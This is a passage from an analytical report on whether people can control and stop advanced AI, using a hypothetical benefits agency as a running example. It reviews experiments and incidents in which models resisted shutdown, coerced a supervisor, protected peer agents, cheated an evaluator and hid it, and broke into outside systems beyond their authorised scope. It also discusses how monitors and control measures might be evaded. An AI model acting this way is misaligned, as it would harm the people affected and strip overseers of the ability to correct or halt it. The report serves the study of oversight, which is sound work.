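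Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the argument on mathematical grounds. Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. Fox points out that the theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs, whereas containment may also depend on how the program works. For example, two programs could give identical answers while one briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem leaves the question open, though he accepts that it applies to containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it.

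Fox still suspects that no general test for containment exists. His evidence includes five role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and, using only typed messages, tried to persuade a volunteer guard to let him out. He succeeded in three. The experiments have no obvious bearing on whether such a test exists, but they suggest that a guard can be the weakest part of a box, even against someone with only human powers of persuasion.

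### Haider's case that containment is unsolvable

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines the computability argument with four others and concludes that containment is fundamentally unsolvable. This conclusion is about complete control, which Haider defines as people being able to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. No minister has ever had that degree of control over a civil servant.

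Haider's first argument draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Haider compares these with the order "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. So a system can't obey every conceivable order. But officials don't need to give that paradoxical order, and an order to stop making payments involves no paradox. Officials can also cancel a credential at the bank without giving the system any order.

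Another argument is that no code of ethics can cover every dilemma, such as a self-driving car's choice between hitting pedestrians and crashing with its passengers. Haider also cites the formal results on corrigibility. Both are reasons to doubt motivation selection, the attempt to give a system the right motives. If these arguments are sound, they make external control more necessary.

The argument from verification is more relevant. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own soundness. Haider imagines an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove the consequences will be good, and whose job is to design a more powerful successor. It can't prove that the successor will always act well. The benefits agency would face a version of this problem if it let each generation of its system design and certify the next. People could still test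 the successor from outside, but the tests would give only a probability that it was safe.

Haider still sees a use for control, and recommends detecting and correcting deviations, monitoring systems while they run, and accepting a small error rate. Most supporters of external control would agree. How small the error rate has to be depends on what the system is allowed to do. At 200,000 decisions a day, a safeguard that fails once in a million decisions fails about every five days. That would be a very good record for benefit payments, but far too many failures if each one could kill a large number of people.

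### The argument from Ashby's law

An older argument from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, doesn't assume that control must be perfect. It rests on the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Variety is the number of distinct states or responses available to something. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the law in its usual form, which is that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls. If the thing controlled has ten states, the controller must be able to respond appropriately to each one.

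Suppose the benefits system can go wrong in twelve ways, officials have three possible responses, and any one response leads to a different result for each fault. Each result can then arise from at most three faults, one for each response, so the officials can't reduce the twelve faults to fewer than four results. If only one result is acceptable, they would need twelve responses to guarantee it. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) expresses variety as entropy, which turns the division of twelve by three into a subtraction. Twelve equally likely faults have about 3.58 bits of variety and three responses have about 1.58, which leaves at least 2 bits, or four results.

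*Keep the Future Human* applies Ashby's law to a superintelligence that might have millions of possible strategies, while a government has a few dozen responses and needs weeks to agree on a new one. It compares people who try to control a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out that a controller must also act often enough, since a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year won't keep a room warm. They cite a related theorem by Conant and Ashby that a good controller needs a good model of what it controls. Officials who can't understand a superintelligence don't have such a model.

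The weak point in this argument is its assumption that each response leads to a different result for each fault, when some responses lead to the same result whatever the fault. If officials cut the power, the system is off, whichever of the twelve faults it had. Similarly, the builder of a prison wall didn't need to think of everything a prisoner might do in the yard.

Officials can also reduce the variety they have to deal with. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. If every action has to pass through the payment gateway, a system that could write novels and design bridges can still only propose payments. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) argues that good control in complex environments also depends on scale. For example, an electricity company has very few ways of responding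 to a data centre, but it can cut power to the whole building.

A defender of the argument can reply that cutting the power leads to a single result only if the cut reaches the whole system. If the system has copied itself elsewhere or persuaded a technician to reconnect it, many results are possible again. Ashby's law then applies to the ways of evading the switch, and officials need an answer to each, including those only the system has thought of. The law also applies fully if the agency wants the system to keep working under close supervision, because most of the results officials care about then depend on the details of what it does. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which rules that keep a subordinate obedient often reduce its ability to deal with the unexpected. Ashby's law is therefore a good argument that people couldn't direct a superintelligence in detail, but a much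 weaker argument that they couldn't stop one.

### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a leading advocate of not building superintelligence, relies less on theorems. In his essay *Control Inversion*, he sets a high standard for meaningful human control, which requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He compares people trying to control a superintelligence to a chief executive whose rapidly growing company goes through nearly a year for every week she experiences. By the time she has read one report, her staff have replaced the strategy it describes, so she is still formally in charge but her orders are out of date.

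The chief executive could slow the company down by making it wait for her approval. If the bank refused every large payment without her signature, her staff couldn't spend the money, however quickly they planned. The benefits agency could likewise require human approval for any change to its eligibility rules. Aguirre would presumably reply that a company that waits for its chief executive loses to one that doesn't, since he names competition and the economic pressure to delegate among the main obstacles to control.

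The claim is then that people won't control a superintelligence, even if control is possible. Aguirre comes close to accepting this. He allows that people might in theory control a superintelligence made of formally verified systems, if they developed it with extreme care and expanded its capability gradually. But he thinks they would have to reverse current priorities and practices almost completely.

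### Rost's routes to a correctable superintelligence

Rost asks what would have to be true for a superintelligent agent with a role in government to accept correction that it could resist. There seem to be three possibilities, and Rost adds a fourth more tentatively:

1. The agent values accepting constraints.
2. Its architecture makes circumvention impossible, however capable it is.
3. It lacks the ability to circumvent the constraints.
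4. Its own reasoning leads it to endorse correction, perhaps because human trust helps it to govern well.

Rost finds a problem with each of the first three. The first restates the alignment problem without solving it. Researchers are working on the second but haven't demonstrated a solution at the relevant level of capability. The third contradicts the assumption that the agent is superintelligent.

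The first route depends entirely on what the agent is disposed to do, so it isn't external control. The second can be, depending on the architecture. A filter that blocks forbidden outputs is external even if the supplier ships it in the same product as the model, because it works whatever the model is disposed to produce. A reluctance trained into the model is a disposition, however deep in the architecture it lies, so it isn't external.

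The third route is the plainest form of external control. Credentials, chip licences and separate control planes are all meant to make a system unable to get around a restriction. Rost's objection to this route seems too quick. Rost defines the agent by its cognitive abilities, which exceed those of any person or institution across most of the work of government. An agent could fit that description and still lack the means to act on what it knows. It might understand the banking system better than any banker and have no access to an account. The dispute is over whether great cognitive ability always leads to such means in the end, and the definition doesn't settle that.

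On the fourth route, the agent is disposed to accept correction, and people's control over its circumstances may help produce that disposition. If the agent needs people to maintain its chips and renew its permissions, it has a reason to keep their trust. Rost leaves open whether this is a separate route or a version of the first. Either way, it is fragile, because the same reasoning would lead the agent to reject correction once it no longer needed anyone.

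Rost also requires that an override not depend on abilities the people in charge lack. An override meets this requirement if a minister only has to let a permission lapse, but not if she must first refute the system's 3,000-page explanation of why suspension would be a disaster.

### What intelligence does not supply

Supporters of external control have a good reply to all these arguments, which is that intelligence doesn't by itself give a system power, hardware or legal standing. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows other writers in using "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Examples include money and control of technologies for computing or generating energy. A system may be very good at acquiring such things, but at first they belong to others, who have to hand them over, be tricked out of them or fail to defend them.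 An AI system can't own a bank account or sign a lease, and it runs on machines that a company can unplug. Fox adds that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute what Turing showed to be uncomputable. A superintelligence would therefore have no general test for predicting what its overseers' programs will do either.

Bales also distinguishes AI systems gaining power from people losing it. In his paper, he mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow.

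*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, sets out the argument that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination can use those skills to gain control of important resources and institutions. Formal checks then become irrelevant, as they often have when a stronger and better-organised group entered a territory. The lack of legal standing is a weak barrier on this view, because a system that can't sign a lease can advise someone who can. If the supplier's director follows all of the system's advice, the system in effect decides what she signs.

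The historical comparison is imperfect because the groups that took over territories generally arrived with their own people, weapons and supplies, whereas an AI system starts with only what others give it. But people plan to give it a great deal. The benefits system has access to millions of tax records and a government account because the agency needs it to have them, and a more capable successor would probably receive more. The reply about power is therefore strongest before people delegate authority, and it weakens as they delegate more.

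### What the holders think should be done

People who expect external control to fail against a superintelligence disagree about what to do. One answer is to solve alignment first. Bostrom's ranking suggests this, as does the view of Soares and colleagues that designers should prevent the incentive to resist from arising. External control would still be useful as protection during testing, but it is hard to know when to stop testing. If no general test can certify an arbitrary system, designers have to build systems in the restricted way that Melo and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, somebody has to decide that the remaining doubt is small enough, and the supplier will probably do so sooner than the minister.

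A more cautious answer is to use very capable systems but withhold authority over irreversible matters. Taking authority back does little good after a mistake that nobody can repair. The agency can usually correct an underpayment, so it could let the system decide claims, but it would not let the system delete the original records. Under the same rule, no government would put such a system in charge of weapons. Rost similarly suggests confining an AI's role to areas where people can judge it by its results. This approach doesn't require anyone to solve alignment or stop the whole industry.

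Rost also explains how such limits give way. After the system does well in one area, a legislature votes to give it another. In an emergency, the system acts beyond its mandate, and the legislature approves afterwards because the action succeeded. The boundaries between areas are also vague, and a very capable system can always point out that housing affects health and health affects employment. Every step may be lawful and even sensible. *Keep the Future Human* argues that calling a system's output advice is misleading when the system is far more powerful than the people it advises and they can't follow its reasons. The minister might keep sole authority over every irreversible decision and still do whatever the system recommends, and she might have to ask it which decisions are irreversible.

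The third answer is prohibition. *Keep the Future Human* argues for prohibiting both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could replace human workers across most kinds of intellectual work, and for building more limited AI instead. The idea has considerable support. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement on superintelligence by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses whether chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could buy time.

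People who think external control will fail can consistently rely on these external controls if the ban takes effect early enough. A ban applies before the system exists, to companies and governments that are no cleverer than the inspectors and need large numbers of chips that other people can count. Older chips and more efficient training would weaken the ban, as they weaken other rules based on computing power.

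A ban also requires countries to stop racing to build artificial general intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* argues that they race because they falsely assume that whoever builds it will control it. If the winner would lose control along with everyone else, no country gains by winning. This argument persuades only governments that believe the winner would lose control. A government that thinks its own engineers have a one-in-three chance of keeping control, and that its rival won't stop, may keep racing.

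The three answers can be combined, since a ban might allow time for work on alignment. But their supporters would advise the minister differently if a supplier offered her a far more capable replacement for the benefits system. Those who want alignment solved first would tell her to refuse until the supplier could show that the system was aligned. Those who would withhold authority over irreversible matters might let her use it for claims, while keeping the records and the rules out of its reach. Supporters of a ban would say that the supplier should never have been allowed to build it.

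## Whether present AI systems act against being stopped

The benefits agency also has to control the system it already has, so it needs to know what current systems do when someone tries to stop them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's published rules for its models and a draft code from Microsoft AI both forbid models from ever resisting shutdown. Some models still resist in experiments. Most of this interference looks like a by-product of doing a task. The evidence for strategic resistance is thinner, and nearly all of it comes from artificial situations.

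### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), and Thorstad examines it in detail. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model was told that its next request would shut it down. They counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

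These models had been asked to finish the problems, and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued that this ambiguity explained much of the resistance. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem. It complied 7% of the time when its instructions didn't mention shutdown, and 84% of the time when they included an instruction to allow one. When the instructions gave allowing the shutdown priority over everything else and explained how to do it, the model complied in all 1,000 runs.

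Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. All three models still complied when Rajamanoharan and Nanda told them that a newer model would replace them. In another version, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three complied every time, as models indifferent to being shut down would.

The 2026 version of Schlatter and colleagues' study tests clearer instructions. Telling models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should allow it even if this interfered with its task reduced this to 67%. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain most of the resistance, although Grok 4 needed much blunter wording than the others.

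Thorstad adds that this was a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the trouble came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the result, but they reassure the benefits agency less, because it can't write a priority rule for every way it might want to intervene. For example, a system told that a shutdown order comes before everything else might obey the order and still work around a cancelled credential.

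Low rates of resistance can also add up. If a system has forty sub-agents and each independently has a 2% chance of resisting, the chance that at least one resists is about 55%. Even a model that complies in all 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

People disagree about how reassuring it is that the resistance comes from the task. If a model resists only because someone told it to finish something, whoever writes its instructions can tell it to stop resisting, which is much easier than removing a lasting desire to survive. But a model can finish almost any task more easily if it keeps running, and it could work this out afresh with each new task. Overseers would then face much the same problem as if it had always wanted to survive. Both points seem right. The experiments give little reason to think these models care about surviving, but they do give the agency a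 reason to put its off switch where the system can't reach it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises in an internal evaluation and had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running under reduced safeguards, and a highly capable model used only for internal research was mainly responsible. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they got into other outside environments too.

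Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that somebody had already cancelled them.

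OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. The panel also reports that no human directed the agents' individual steps.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) had described agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test called ExploitGym. METR and Redwood instead concluded, in a passage quoted in *The Law of Stop*, that the agents seemed mainly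 interested in how the program that graded them worked.

The agents' interest in the scorer is evidence against reading the incident as an attempt to survive. Agents that wanted to preserve themselves would have had better uses for an internet connection than studying how a test was scored. That interest makes more sense for agents whose training had rewarded high scores. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. The break-in therefore looks like a by-product of a task, as with the maths problems, but on a much larger scale. This offers little reassurance, since Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whatever the agents wanted.

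According to the UN panel, the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which is strategic behaviour even if their only aim was a better score. The panel also reports that OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, and that the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. They may have been defending their means of communication, or they may have arrived at the same solution again because they faced the same exercises, which still gave them a reason to build a board.

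i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR has documented agents giving up their own chances of completing a task to benefit their group. That doesn't look like self-preservation either, and it isn't quite ordinary task pursuit, since these agents sacrificed their own results.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Many of those evaluations may have given the model no opportunity to reach anything outside the test environment, so the ratio of about one incident per 35,000 transcripts is not a reliable failure rate.

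A customer's system would normally run with more safeguards than the agents in OpenAI's evaluation had. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have identified the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, so the benefits agency would want an outsider to test the claim.

In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exceeding its scope is a different failure from resisting a stop. The benefits system, for example, might open tax records it has no permission to read and still halt when told to. The Astra tests are therefore evidence of by-product interference at most. Shelving the model was itself an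 external control, and was easy to do before any customer depended on the model.

### Interference without a task to finish

Some models interfere with a shutdown even when it doesn't threaten any task. Thorstad describes a test by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude 4 tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown. This is the clearest case of strategic resistance among these experiments, because the threat depended entirely on what the supervisor knew and feared.

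Lynch and colleagues also tried a version in which the models had no explicit goal and the planned replacement shared their priorities. Most models still attempted coercion. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it, and others didn't trust the description of the replacement. Lynch and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning, or suspicion of the set-up. The set-up did look rather like a test, because the same inbox contained both evidence of an affair and a five o'clock deadline.

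A larger study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, 2026), tested 17 models to see whether AI agents protect one another. Financial Express reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common with more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

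According to the German trade site etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers asked the agents only to explore their environment, so the shutdown would not have interrupted any work. They did this to rule out the explanation that the agents were protecting a task. The result is therefore evidence against the view that unfinished work accounts for all resistance.

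But giving the agents an unrelated task stopped the interference almost completely, so whatever motive they had was weak enough for ordinary work to displace it. Presenting shutdown as routine also reduced interference considerably across all the models. Perhaps agents told to look around, with nothing else to do, acted on the most dramatic thing they found. That wouldn't explain why they interfered less when they didn't know the agent due for shutdown, which looks more like loyalty or an imitation of it.

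This result doesn't fit neatly into any grade of non-cooperation. The agents weren't indifferent, and their interference wasn't a by-product of an assigned task, because they had none. Calling it strategic resistance would require evidence that the agents adjusted their behaviour to what their overseers knew, and neither the effect of numbers nor the effect of familiarity shows that.

Other experiments also find that the presence of a second model affects how models respond to shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* put four models through decisions about their own shutdown, first with no mention of another model and then with one mentioned. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases alone and 43% when a peer was mentioned, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 2% to 83%. Behavior across the four models ranged from strategic override to full compliance.

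*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models protected a peer in up to 99% of cases after learning only that they had interacted with it before. Nobody had told them to protect it, and they went against their assigned goal to do so. They protected even uncooperative peers, though less often than cooperative ones.

The cause of this behaviour is unknown. University of California researchers who studied it suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may be copying human writing in which people protect loved ones and even strangers. They also considered that models may have a general reluctance to harm other agents, or something like solidarity with other AI systems. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five models appeared to show consideration for other models, and found behaviour consistent with it in many of their seven test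 environments. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family. Cassel and colleagues warn that such regard could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate, but say it is unclear whether it played any part in the Hugging Face incident.

The benefits agency can act on these results without knowing the motive. It might have planned to have a second AI system watch the first and suspend it when something looked wrong. The second may be a poor choice for that job if the two come from the same developer or have worked together for months. A program with fixed rules has no peers to protect, so the agency would do better to let the AI monitor raise the alarm and have the program, or a person, suspend the payments.

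### Separating task pursuit from strategic resistance

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control. They assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply in real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and gave the same rating to the evidence for strategic deception, which came from a broader set of studies. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on whether its findings would apply in real use.

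The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show how newer ones behave. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that striking positive results are over-represented among the studies they reviewed, because null results attract less attention. Even with this possible bias toward positive results, the evidence was rated only weak.

More experiments of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a high rate of resistance doesn't reveal the reason for it. It would be more useful to vary the possible reasons separately. Suppose researchers run a copy of the benefits system in a simulated agency, and the bank refuses one of its payments. The system may report the problem and wait, or it may use a second account that it has no permission to use. The researchers count how often it uses the second account, and change one thing at a time:

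| What the researchers change | Result that would point to task pursuit | Result that would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal comes from a network fault or from officials | The system uses the second account equally often | It uses the account more often against officials, which suggests resistance to them |
| Another system will pay the claim anyway | Use of the second account stops | Use continues, so the unpaid claim wasn't the reason |
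| Officials are or aren't reviewing the logs | No difference | Use rises when nobody is looking, which suggests strategy |
| The refusal is or isn't the first step in replacing the system | No difference | Use rises before a replacement, which suggests self-preservation |

Task pursuit and strategic resistance can occur together, since a system might hide from officials to finish its work. The researchers therefore need to combine the second and third changes. Suppose the system uses the second account in 5% of runs when officials are reading the logs and 35% when they aren't. With 1,000 runs of each kind, chance couldn't plausibly explain that gap, so the system is responding to surveillance. If both figures fall to almost nothing once another system will pay the claim, the system was hiding to finish the task. If the gap remains, the system has some other reason to hide, and an instruction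 about priorities is less likely to fix the behavior.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simpler test for one part of this question. A model considers the same decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. An unbiased model should give the same recommendation both times. A biased model cites made-up costs of switching when it would be replaced, and dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. The minister could usefully run this test before asking the benefits system whether to renew its own contract. But the test measures only what a model recommends, and a model that gives biased advice might still stop when told to.

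All these tests are less reliable when the model suspects it is being tested. In a third of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's basic version, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Comparing two conditions reduces this problem if the model is equally suspicious in both. It doesn't help if the change between conditions causes the suspicion, as a message announcing that nobody is reading the logs this week would. The researchers would have to let the model discover that the logs are going unread from ordinary details, such as review dates that have passed without a review.

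Uuk and colleagues think that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour may never be possible, because responsible researchers wouldn't run them. The agency could run a milder test. During a drill, staff could cancel one of the system's credentials without notice while a few test payments are waiting, then compare the system's response with the logs from the last real network failure.

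## Whether stops come in time and reach the whole system

In the benefits agency's drill in May, payments stopped nineteen minutes after the chief executive's call. Stopping them in a real emergency would take longer, because someone would first have to notice the fault and the chief executive would have to decide what to do about it. A stop comes in time only if people notice the fault, decide what to do and carry out the stop before the harm becomes irreversible.

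Suppose the system starts paying fraudsters at nine in the morning, and they will have moved the money abroad by five in the afternoon. If the bank notices at eleven, the chief executive takes an hour to decide and carrying out the stop takes another 19 minutes, payments stop at 12.19 and the bank can still recover most of the money. If the bank notices at half past four, the same steps stop payments at 5.49, which is too late. When the system wrongly rejected the seasonal workers, the agency took three months to find out, so carrying out the stop within a minute of the decision wouldn't have saved anyone's home.

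How soon a harm must be stopped often varies from person to person. One claimant loses her flat after two missed payments, while another has savings that last until summer. *The Law of Stop* argues that existing institutions are much weaker at two extremes: small harms that someone must interrupt before they add up, and catastrophes that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record.

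Officials can also slow the harm. Perez points out that physics determines how long a train takes to brake, but a speed limit or a minimum distance between trains can ensure that it stops in time. Holding payments to new bank accounts overnight likewise leaves time to stop them. Or the agency could speed up the decision by having a program suspend payments whenever refusals suddenly rise. But if the program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in any hour, it will suspend payments unnecessarily about nine times a year.

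### What stopped harmful systems

The broadest evidence on how often anything stops a harmful AI system comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The October 2026 version of his paper starts from 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules, then fixed the rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Neither model had access to the other's answers. The coding excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

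In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from:

- companies' or other private decisions (76)
- orders by agencies or executives (58)
- court orders (41)
- platforms or cloud providers cutting a system off (34)
- technical cut-offs inside the system (32)

Kill switches in the strict sense were therefore the rarest kind of stop. In a more typical case, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after Tay began producing racist posts.

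The 80% depends on what counts as a stop. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count. When a security robot ran into a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall, the mall docked its robots within days, and he records no stop. Yet he does record one in a case that looks rather similar, when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

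The nearest case to the benefits agency is Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically issued false debt notices. Perez classifies it as a court-ordered stop because a court set aside one of the debts in 2019, although the government had already stopped raising debts by that method. His figures show that stops are rare among reported harms, but we can't tell from them how many of the 241 came in time, because he doesn't report how long detection, decision and execution took.

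### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident that would have been impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, somebody had a usable stop and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

That four-to-one ratio reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems in the October version of the full paper, which breaks the 632 cases down by kind of harm and by how autonomous the system was. Perez counts a self-driving car as agentic, but not automatic emergency braking. The paper's abstract gives only the overall split, as does Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026), which reprints the abstract, so a reader of either could wrongly conclude that stopping AI is nearly always a legal problem.

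| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy** | | | |
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

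The benefits system belongs to two of these groups. It mostly threatens economic harm, and cases of economic harm nearly always lacked the authority. But it is also agentic, and agentic cases usually lacked the technology. The data can't show which matters more, because few of the incidents resemble a faulty benefits system. Only 120 of the 1,213 involved agentic systems, and 81 of those did physical harm, which leaves 39 that are even loosely similar. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents.

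The physical category is also broader than its name suggests, since 18 of its 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez calls the whole breakdown exploratory because it wasn't among the hypotheses he registered in advance.

The large share of legal gaps depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counts deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spread through platforms as legal gaps because he judges that victims mainly lacked someone with a legal duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. But he also acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and he accepts that a reader who gave this more weight would count many of the cases as technical gaps.

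### Autonomy and the limits of the data

Stops were more common with more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18% of incidents with non-agentic systems, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with agentic systems. After adjusting for the kind of harm, Perez estimates that the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones.

This is compatible with the finding that agentic systems often lacked the technology for a stop, because that finding covers only incidents in which nothing stopped the system. Self-driving cars may explain some of both results. A regulator can suspend a company's permit, as California did with Pony.ai's driverless testing in 2021, even if nothing on board could have stopped the car in the second before a crash. Perez doesn't claim to know whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines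 are more dangerous.

He found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case is clear evidence that the system resisted strategically. The median incident dates from 2024, so the database contains little about the newest agents.

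The coding is uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these results score 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez settled disagreements using a procedure he had set in advance, and decided the cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed five, so two models can make the same mistake. The models agreed less about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it, so the finding on autonomy is one of the weaker ones.

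The selection of incidents is a bigger problem for judging how well stops work. The database collects reported harms, so a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it, and the 80% is not the failure rate of stops in general. The figure seems fairly reliable for the incidents in the database. The main results hold when Perez uses only the incidents on which both models agreed, and resolving contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

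### Ninety minutes and 84 days

Two episodes that began in the same week of June 2026 show how differently the stages can turn out.

The export-control order of 12 June gave Anthropic ninety minutes to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *The Law of Stop*. Fable 5 was the public version of the same model, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic couldn't identify the foreign users in time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

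Anthropic carried out the stop quickly because it controlled access to the models and didn't have to find each user. But the stop cut off too many people. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, it could have cut off only them, and Americans would have kept their access.

Whether the stop came in time is harder to judge. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. There may have been no deadline to meet if Anthropic was right, but if the government was right, somebody could have used the bypass during the three days that Fable 5 was public before the order. The stop took at most ninety minutes to carry out and nineteen days to reverse fully. Perez describes a staged return, which ended on 1 July after Anthropic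 had trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

Neither model did anything to stay in service, so the withdrawal is evidence about cutting off customers, not about halting a system that resists.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the date in August, detection took 44 to 74 days and notification took the remaining 10 to 40.

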